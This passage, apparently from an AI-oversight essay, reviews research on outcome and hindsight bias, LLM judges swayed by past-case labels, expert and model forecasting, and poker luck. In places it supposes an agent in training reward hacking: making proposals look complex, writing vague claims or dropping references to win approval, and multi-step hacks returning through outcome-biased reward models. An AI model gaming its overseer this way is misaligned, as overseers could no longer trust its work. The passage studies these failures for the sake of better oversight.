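In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, a much larger sample than the original twenty students. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the success with the failure or copy an earlier answer. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8% risk.

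| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 1.10 means that about 78% of the time, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about a failure. In the original experiment, $d$ was 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the original participants rated both versions. The replication used a single medical story, so it cannot show how large the effect is for other kinds of decisions.

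Participants in the replication differed from Baron and Hershey's on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 people in the replication said outcomes should not count, and the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which a good decision-maker does consider. They also answered it after rating the decision, when they may have wanted to justify their rating. The 44 who rejected outcomes still rated the operation higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). With so few people, the size of that gap is uncertain (the 95% interval for $d$ runs from 0.21 to 1.08), but the result agrees with what Baron and Hershey found.

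### How likely a known result seems afterwards

Baron and Hershey told people the odds, but researchers who measure hindsight bias ask people to estimate them. The standard design comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper.

Participants read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible endings. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of them read a false one. Among English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read the false ending that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance,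 compared with 21% among those who read no ending.

Fischhoff ran six versions of this test with four events. Telling judges that an event had a particular ending raised their estimate of that ending's probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

This alone does not prove an error, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas. Fischhoff then asked another group, who also knew an ending, to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. A third group guessed how students who had not known the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Both gaps are errors, because the right answer to each question is what people without the information actually said.

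The reported ending also changed how people read the evidence. One detail in the description was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed that the British had won rated this detail 5.78, while those who had read no ending rated it 4.28. People who know the result have already reinterpreted the rest of the story around it, which helps explain why they cannot simply ignore the result when they judge.

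Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 people and a $d$ of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Both failed attempts added a measure of depressive symptoms and their titles are similar, so they may be the same study.

Reviews that pool many studies find a modest effect, though it can still decide close cases. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a $d$ of 0.39. At that size, a person who knows the result would give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared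 with 50% without the bias.

### A flood judged in advance and afterwards

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) ran the experiment closest to the choice between approval and hindsight feedback. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator during the winter, when the river usually froze and no boats used it. Ice or debris caught under the lowered bridge could dam the river and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge.

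The students applied a cost-benefit test that American courts use for negligence, known as the Hand formula after the judge who stated it. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the harm $L$:

$$B<P\times L$$

The operator would cost \$100,000 a year and a flood would cost \$1,000,000, so the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. The students had to judge that chance from conflicting testimony. A meteorologist reported dangerous water levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired colleague claimed to remember four or five cases in 40 years.

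Twenty-five students heard the recording as a planning hearing, with the city still deciding whether to hire an operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical testimony as a trial. In their version, the city had not hired an operator, a loose barge had blocked the river, and a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told these students to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

In advance, 24% of students wanted to hire the operator, but after the flood 57% thought the city should have done so. About three in four overseers would thus approve of an AI's proposal to save the money if they rated it in advance, but most would disapprove if they rated it after the flood.

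Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a warning. The judge told 25 of the students at the trial that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people might have to write the alternatives down, as they did in earlier studies where the technique worked.

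A fairly small difference in estimated risk produced the large difference in verdicts. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski give for each verdict combine to a mean estimate of roughly 9% before the flood and 13% after it, on either side of the 10% threshold. Hindsight would have affected the verdicts much less if the operator had cost \$10,000 or \$500,000.

Besides the known result, a trial differs from a hearing in its purpose, which is to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that both groups had to apply the same 10% rule, and that the trial group also gave higher probabilities. They concede that the trial left out the usual instructions on the burden of proof, which may have made the effect larger. No group judged the city after a winter without a flood. Such a group might have praised the saving even more than the planners did, so the experiment, which covered only reviews prompted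 by a bad result, does not show that hindsight feedback is too cautious on average.

### Whether expertise protects

Students may be easier to sway than the specialists who would oversee an advanced AI. Many countries require courts to judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known at the time, so the law already relies on trained people to set a result aside. According to Roese and Vohs (2012), studies have repeatedly found hindsight bias in judgments of defendants' conduct. Most of that evidence comes from laypeople. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with professional judges, who considered a harm more foreseeable when they knew it had occurred and were then more likely to find negligence. The researchers who ran the experiment call earlier evidence on judges sparse and inconsistent.

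The evidence on doctors gives some reason to think experience reduces outcome bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, surveyed 181 doctors and medical students in the United States. In one set of questions, a friend turns down a guaranteed \$10 to bet on a coin flip, and the respondent rates the decision after learning whether the bet won or lost. Of the 181 respondents, 86 rated bets higher overall when they won, and another 86 showed no difference. On a scale where 12 is the maximum bias, students averaged 1.8 and fully qualified senior doctors 0.6.

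Liaw and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Doctors may learn over a career to separate luck from judgment, or they may become more confident and so less willing to change a first opinion for any reason. That confidence would make an overseer less likely to be swayed by the result, but also less likely to change their mind when they should. Seniority and the other factors in the statistical models accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between people. An implausibly large number of medical students gave their age as 56 or older, which casts doubt on some of the answers.

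The same respondents also rated medical decisions, and their ratings showed a similar but weaker pattern. These questions were a poorer test because the good and bad results came from different patients having different operations. Liaw and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which Caplan and colleagues found that the outcome affected anaesthetists' ratings of whether a patient's anaesthetic care had been appropriate.

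Experience made no detectable difference to outcome bias among pilots. Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked 60 pilots to rate weather-related decisions by hypothetical pilots. When a flight ended well, they rated the decision as better and less risky, and thought they would have been more likely to make it themselves. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports that the study set the threshold for experts at 2,000 hours in command. In one scenario, a pilot continues an approach although the radar shows heavy rain, and either lands safely or has to escape a sudden downdraft.

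Flying near a storm has no agreed risk figure like the 8% in the heart case. A pilot who reads about the downdraft may reasonably conclude that the weather was worse than it sounded, so some of this effect could reflect sound inference. The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey, described in The Psychologist, in which pilots tended to rate the decision to fly much more harshly when the flight ended in a crash.

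These studies suggest that expertise may reduce outcome bias but doesn't remove it. The professionals judged short written cases, and a specialist who spends a week reviewing a real project might show more or less of the bias.

### Language models that see past decisions

A language model acting as overseer could have similar weaknesses. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) tested how seven models decide refund, warranty and claim requests when they also see similar past cases. The researchers could change the facts of each past case separately from its label, which recorded whether someone had approved or denied it. The label didn't record whether an approval turned out well, so this was not a direct test of outcome bias.

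In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The written policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. With no past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. Yao and colleagues then showed it three weaker claims with labels giving the decision, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model approved the ten-minute request in none of six attempts when the three claims were labelled "deny", and every time when the same claims were labelled "approve".

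The researchers repeated this with 65 close calls under nine policies. The table gives the change in approval rate, in percentage points, for the main set of past cases.

| Model | Labels changed from "deny" to "approve" | Unlabelled strong claims shown instead of unlabelled weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
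| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (no clear effect) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (no clear effect) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (no clear effect) | −27.2 |

Four of the models followed the labels, but the larger Claude and GPT models did not. All seven approved fewer requests after strong claims than after weak ones. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with another guest's lack of running water. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether the models were using the comparison to identify what the request lacked or had raised their standard for approval.

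Instructions only partly reduced the label effect in DeepSeek. Without any instruction, the effect in this test was 39.0 points. A sentence telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced it to 29.1. Similarly, the outcome still influenced the students who believed they had ignored it, although a model may follow labels for different reasons.

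Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so the labels would probably affect its judgments less on clear-cut ones. They summarise related work with similar results. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing a judge model an earlier score for the same item moves its own score towards the earlier one. Temkit found, across 12 models, that positive or negative messages earlier in a conversation shift later judgments, most of all when the model is unsure. A direct test of outcome bias would give a model the same plan and odds twice, once with a successful outcome and once with a failure.

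### What withholding the result achieves

These experiments give good evidence that knowing the result changes people's ratings, even when they know the odds and are trying to be fair. The warning in the flood trial had no measurable effect, so withholding the result is more reliable than telling people to ignore it.

However, the experiments do not show that judgments made in advance are accurate. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey had a group who rated the operation without learning the result, so we can't tell whether a success inflates the rating, a death lowers it, or both.

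The flood experiment included advance judgments but had no correct answer to compare them with. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate the chance of events that have not happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. If the true yearly risk was 15%, the students who had seen the flood gave the closer estimates, and training on advance approval would have taught an AI to skip a worthwhile precaution.

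A study that Fischhoff summarises checked forecasts against events. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various developments, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Too many of the events they had judged extremely unlikely or impossible happened. Hindsight could not have affected these forecasts, but they were still poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the events occurred.

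### How known results reach an advance rating

The results of earlier plans can still affect a rating made in advance, for example through a reward model. If the people whose ratings trained the model already knew how those plans turned out, it learned from outcome-biased scores, even though it now scores new plans before their results are known.

The effect depends on which cases people rated. A reward model that reads only the plan cannot know whether a particular patient will live, so it learns something close to the average rating for plans of that kind. If the physicians' heart operations in its training data succeeded 92% of the time, the ratings from Baron and Hershey's students would average

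$$0.92\times 0.85+0.08\times(-0.05)\approx 0.78$$

Luck has mostly averaged out, and the score is reasonable. But organisations tend to investigate failures more closely than successes. If half of the rated operations had ended in death, the average would fall to 0.40, and the reward model would undervalue the operation even though its risks had not changed.

If developers keep refitting the reward model to ratings people make after seeing the results, multi-step hacks could gradually return, just as they could with an overseer who learned from past runs to approve trivial tests. Theorem 3.1 does not cover this, because it deals only with how an action can affect its own approval. Developers could avoid the problem by fitting reward models only to ratings people recorded before the results came in.

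An overseer, human or AI, can also learn of past results through stored records. Before judging a new plan, it may look up similar plans that someone labelled good or bad after seeing how they went. Yao and colleagues tested what happens when those labels are wrong. They reversed every label in a store of 780 past cases and used a keyword search to pick cases from it. DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the false labels, and the shift was still 15.6 points after the researchers removed all near-copies of the request. They detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

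Human overseers also remember how earlier decisions turned out. Paz Goncalves Martins and colleagues worry that pilots may hastily copy a decision that worked for someone else and reject one that didn't. The result can also affect the reputation of whoever made the decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants predicted that a physician would be more competent in future if a treatment had succeeded, although the physician had only recommended it and hospital staff had carried it out. One participant explained that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions". An overseer who thinks this way would more readily approve of an AI that had been lucky before.

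Some of this influence is useful, since an overseer who never learned any results could not improve. But hindsight bias makes people underestimate how much they have to learn from results. Weeks or months after Nixon's trips, the participants tried to recall their own forecasts. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. As they remembered it, almost nothing they had called unlikely had occurred. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this failure to notice how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. An overseer who misremembered their forecasts in this way would see little reason to change how they judge the next plan, unless they had written the forecasts down.

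## Studies that rate plans first and then carry them out

Writing a rating down in advance protects it from faulty memory. If somebody then carries out the plan, researchers can also compare the rating with the result and measure how well advance approval predicts success. Few researchers have done this, because carrying out a plan costs far more than asking people about an imaginary operation.

### Forty-three research ideas before and after the work

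The most direct test is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, the same team collected ideas for research on prompting language models from human experts and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers rated the written ideas and judged the AI's to be more novel.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. AI had written 24 of the ideas and humans had written 19. Each researcher picked a topic and received a random idea on it, without learning who had written it. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about their results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code on scales from 1 to 10.

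| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers first scored effectiveness by how well they expected a method to perform, and after the work was done, by how well it had performed against existing methods. They expected the AI ideas to beat the human ideas by 1.17 points, but the AI ideas ended up 0.66 points behind. The AI ideas' scores therefore fell 1.83 points further than the human ideas' scores, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The advantage reviewers expected didn't appear, but the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse, because the final 0.66-point difference could easily be chance when each idea counts once.

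Si and colleagues also treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, and the human ideas then did score significantly higher for effectiveness. But several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether human ideas are better.

Within each group, the advance ratings were little help in picking the ideas that would work. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. Among AI ideas, the correlation between excitement and actual effectiveness was −0.32, so the ideas rated more exciting tended to work less well. These figures are imprecise, since with 24 ideas a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. In the worked example with 100 plans, the overseer's approval had a correlation of 0.71 with true worth. The reviewers seem to have done worse, although some of the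 difference must be due to luck, since only one researcher tried each idea.

### Why the AI ideas lost more

The second group of reviewers may have been harsher than the first, and they had more to criticise. Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that a method would work, and one noted that an AI idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen measurements and heavy computing requirements. However, they held the human projects to the same standard, and those projects' effectiveness scores barely moved. Stricter standards can explain the difference between the AI and human projects only if the AI proposals had more flaws that were hard to see on paper, and missing those flaws is an error in advance judgment.

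The researchers changed both kinds of idea about equally, with 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea. In six AI ideas, they replaced human evaluation of the output with automatic scoring to save time and money, which removed something reviewers might have valued. One of the six was to include ratings from native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had praised in advance as a possible major contribution. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusion.

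People who carried out AI ideas also worked fewer hours than those who carried out human ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), though they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers rated the two groups almost identically on code quality and on how closely the project followed the plan, so poor execution is not a convincing explanation.

The later scores also have a weakness, because those reviewers knew the results. Novelty scores for AI ideas fell by about a point, even though running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised similar earlier work once they saw the details. They may also have let disappointing results lower their other scores, as Baron and Hershey's students did with the heart operation. The effectiveness score is the safest to rely on because it is tied most closely to the measurements.

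The remaining possibility is that the AI's proposals appealed to reviewers for reasons unrelated to whether they would work, which the study didn't test directly. Polished prose is an unlikely reason, since the team had used a language model to put all the proposals into one style for the earlier study. Ambitious promises are a more likely reason. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Nobody had trained the AI on these reviewers' scores, so the judging error was present before any training that could make it worse.

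### Later models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, so these results are evidence about judges but not about the ideas that current AI systems produce. No team appears to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers only the advance ratings. In blind review, proposals from recent models scored 20 points below 2026 papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation. This seems to be the reverse of what Si and colleagues found, but the comparison was harder for the AI because its proposals were rated against ideas that had already become papers, whereas the human experts in the earlier study wrote their ideas for that study. Reviewers also flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and may have marked them down for it. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, so we can't tell whether the low expectations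 were right.

Repeating the study might now cost much less, because AI can do some of the work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 carried out ideas from several other models, and between 42% and 78% of them ran successfully. On one task, however, ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran 84% of the time when Claude implemented them and 42% when GPT-5 did. A single attempt therefore doesn't reliably measure how good an idea is.

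### Experts' forecasts of experiments

Forecasts of experimental results give much larger samples, because researchers run the experiments anyway. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 payment schemes and psychological incentives would affect people's effort on a tedious task. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with accuracy.

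Experts as a group estimated the size of the effects more accurately than non-experts but were no better at ranking the incentives. Training reinforces an action when its approval is higher than that of the alternatives, so an overseer who ranks actions correctly can train an agent well even if every score is too high.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Overestimating every effect would not change which of two interventions looks better, but it would favor intervening over doing nothing. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to correct the forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to forecasters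 with good records.

Forecasters did worse in a larger trial of similar options. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 programmes meant to get 61,293 gym members to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly gym visits, but outside forecasters could not predict which would be most effective. One likely reason is that the programmes differed less from one another than the payment schemes did. If so, advance approval would be least reliable for choosing among plans that all look sensible, and a capable agent would often present such a choice.

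### Grant reviewers' scores and later output

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the scores reviewers gave to more than 130,000 research plans funded by the US National Institutes of Health with what the projects produced. Among these funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, even after controlling for the applicant's record. The reviewers therefore knew something about the projects that could not be learned from the applicants' records.

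This evidence covers only the proposals that won funding. Agencies seldom pay for a project they have rejected, so nobody can count the good ones they turned down. Investors have the same problem with start-ups they decline.

Leaving out rejected proposals also makes reviewers look less accurate than they are, because the funded proposals all have similar, high scores. In the worked example, approval correlates with worth at 0.71 across all plans. If the overseer funds only the top fifth, the correlation among funded plans falls to about 0.42. Reviewers' scores can therefore be weakly related to results among funded grants even when reviewers judge the full set of applications much better. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random instead of carrying out the reviewers' favourites.

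Grant scores may also depend more on the applicant than on the plan. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?*, ran an experiment with the Dutch Research Council. All panel members saw the applicants' CVs, but half received a one-paragraph summary instead of the full proposal. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on the rankings. An overseer who relied on an agent's record would also reward its past luck.

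### Whether AI models predict results better

An AI overseer would only need to forecast as well as the people it replaced. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared experts with a language model at judging which of two published ideas had performed better. They gave 25 experts 45 pairs chosen to be difficult. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on the same 45 pairs and 77% of the time on the full test of 1,585 pairs.

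Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full test. This slightly understates its performance, because an answer counted only if the model picked the same idea when the order was reversed. The trained system also predicted results for 33 comparisons based on the unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, and got 21 right (63.6%). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence.

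Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward model. It would fit advance approval in one respect, since it learned from the results of other people's research rather than from the results of the agent being trained. But it tended to favour complex and specialised ideas, and its accuracy dropped to around 61% when the more complex and specialised idea was the worse one. An agent in training could learn to make its proposals look complex and specialised.

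In the natural sciences, models that had not been trained for the task did roughly as well as experts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and experts about 20%. The experts had a better idea of which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome.

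This can be consistent with the finding that confident forecasters in social science were less accurate, because the two measures differ. An expert can recognise that an experiment is unpredictable and still misjudge their own skill. For an overseer, recognising unpredictability is more useful than judging one's own skill, because it shows which plans need more investigation before approval.

In social science, models have done better. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and matched or beat human forecasters. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for field experiments, which are closer to the plans an overseer would have to judge.

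Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on economics trials, giving them only the plans that researchers had registered in advance. For 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models' stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should, and the ranges were wider for harder questions. AI forecasters are therefore not always poor at judging their own limits. Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same trials.

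*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like overseeing a research agent. Three AI models proposed changes to machine-learning programs and carried them out, and five models predicted the effect of each change from its description and code. Across 269 changes, the best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning that predictions and results shared about half of their variation. Under a simple bell-curve model, the change Claude rated highest would deliver about 70% of the gain of the best change, close to the 71% for the imaginary overseer in the worked example.

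Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large changes, because the best model's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each 1-point rise in the actual change. Any forecaster without complete information shows this pattern, since extreme results are partly luck. An overseer needs to know the reverse, which is how much change to expect for a given prediction. For a straight-line fit, that slope is

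$$\frac{R^2}{0.61}=\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx 0.80$$

Actual changes were thus about 20% smaller than Claude Opus 5.5 predicted. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models, so all five models overestimated the size of the changes, much as human forecasters do. Models' predictions about their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' predictions about the same ideas.

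### Unfamiliar plans

Judges may distrust a plan because it is unfamiliar. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers evaluated 15 medical research proposals and gave lower scores to the highly novel ones. The lower scores may have been justified, because novel projects may fail more often, but the experiment did not measure how the projects turned out.

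The reviewers of AI ideas showed no such aversion. They rated those ideas as more novel and expected more of them. Perhaps judges like a proposal that sounds original as long as they can easily follow it, and mark down one that departs from what they know. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by carrying out the proposals.

AI judges can reward the appearance of novelty too. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired each of 26 early research ideas, in the version that the original researchers went on to carry out, with a quick, untested AI rewrite. An AI judge preferred the rewrite overall in ten pairs and the researchers' version in 13. In the other three, its preference changed when the order was reversed. Some of the rewrites might have worked, so this does not prove the judge wrong.

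The judge's treatment of evidence is more worrying. On novelty alone, it had preferred the researchers' versions by 19 to 3. When Li and Chen had a judge check claims against published work, that lead shrank to 13 to 9. The researchers' specific claims resembled other recent papers, while several claims in the rewrites were too general to match anything. In a separate pilot, the judge counted a proposal's citations against its originality. An agent trained to win this kind of approval would learn to make vague claims and leave out its references.

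AlphaGo's Move 37 shows that an overseer's approval can depend heavily on what the overseer tries to predict. The part of the program that imitated human players put the probability of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. An overseer who asked whether a professional would play it would have given it almost no approval. An overseer who asked how likely AlphaGo was to win afterwards could have approved it, but only with unusually good judgment of the position. Most moves that professionals would almost never play are bad, so distrusting them is sensible on average. But this distrust can also lead an overseer to reject the rare good ones, which are where an agent could most outperform its overseer.

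### Which errors averaging would remove

Much of the error in these ratings looks like noise. In the incentives experiment, the average forecast beat 96% of individuals, which could not have happened if they had all made the same mistakes. Reviewers of research ideas also disagree often. Li and Chen cite an agreement rate of 56.1% for experts ranking ideas in the earlier study by Si's team, where chance would give 50%. They compare this with rates of 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two conferences.

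Averaging helps only if the individual judgments contain some information. The experts who compared pairs of ideas for Wen and colleagues agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people flipping coins. If each expert had independently been right 55% of the time, the majority would have been right about 59% of the time, but it was right only 48.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because there were only 45 pairs, but it suggests that the experts' judgments of these difficult cases contained very little information.

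Many judges make other errors in the same direction. Social scientists overestimated effects, reviewers expected too much of the AI ideas, and mathematical complexity often misled experts. Larger panels of similar people would repeat these errors.

Using several AI models may not help either. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to eight hours to predict how laboratory experiments would rank on a measured result, such as reaction yield. The models could search the web and run simulations. The best setup reached an average rank correlation of 0.478 with the results on the public tasks, many of which the team had selected for difficulty. GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort and was no more accurate.

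The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to a shared habit of assuming that results rise or fall steadily with some simple property. If the models' errors had been independent, their correlation with one another would have been only about 0.11 (0.33 squared), and averaging enough models would have removed almost all the error. With the agreement Tu and colleagues observed, and treating rank correlations like ordinary ones, even an unlimited number of such models would reach only about

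$$\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{0.52}}\approx 0.46$$

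## Evidence from poker and basketball on telling skill from luck

Forecasts of research results are hard to grade because the results are partly luck, especially when only one person has tried each idea. Poker bets are easier to grade because the rules and the deck are public, so anyone who can see the cards can calculate a bet's expected value, the average amount it would win or lose over many repetitions. But the players see one result at a time, and chance often hides whether they bet well. To improve, they have to judge a decision separately from its result, as an overseer would.

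### How long luck can hide skill

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared cards. Players bet as the shared cards appear. A player wins the pot by having the best five-card hand at the end or by being the only one who hasn't folded (given up). Players count their winnings in big blinds, named after a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.

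Suppose a player wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands on average, and the results of 100-hand blocks have a standard deviation of 100. After $n$ blocks, the player's average result has a standard error (the typical size of the luck left in it) of $100/\sqrt{n}$. A common rule is to trust an edge once it reaches two standard errors, which happens when

$$5=\frac{2\times 100}{\sqrt{n}},\quad\text{so}\quad n=1{,}600$$

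That is 160,000 hands. After 10,000 hands, a player with this edge would still be behind about 31% of the time.

The standard deviation of 100 is a round but realistic number. *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on the game, gives a typical range of 70 to 90. At 80, the player would need about 102,000 hands. Poker between two players is more volatile. Simulated matches in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) imply a standard deviation of about 130, which would raise the number of hands to 270,000.

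Palomäki and colleagues also simulated 900 equally skilled players, each with an edge of 3 big blinds per 100 hands. With a big blind of one euro, each could expect to win €6,000 over 200,000 hands. The luckiest won more than €15,000 and the unluckiest lost about €5,000. These were the extremes of a large group, but a real player has only one record and can't tell where it falls in the range.

Large differences in skill show up much sooner. Palomäki and colleagues cite a simulation by van Loon and colleagues, based on 456 million online hands, that compared the best players with the worst. Skill began to outweigh chance after about 1,500 hands. The number of hands needed falls with the square of the edge, so if an edge of 5 big blinds takes 160,000 hands to detect, an edge of 50 would take 1,600. Likewise, outcome rewards can quickly show that a strategy is terrible, but showing which of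 two sensible strategies is better takes far more data.

Even a large edge in poker can be hard to confirm when humans have to play the hands. Four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against the program Claudico, which lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, but according to Burch and colleagues, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

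### Whether poker players avoid judging by results

Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a decision by its result. Annie Duke, a former professional player, popularised it in her book *Thinking in Bets* (2018). Her opening example is a pass that the football coach Pete Carroll called one yard from the goal line at the end of the 2015 Super Bowl. An opponent intercepted it, and commentators condemned the call. Duke argues that the call was defensible because interceptions from that position are rare. She describes from experience how players try to avoid resulting, but her book doesn't measure how well they succeed.

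No published study appears to have tested whether poker players show outcome bias when they rate other people's decisions, although Baron and Hershey's method would work just as well with poker hands. Existing studies measure related abilities.

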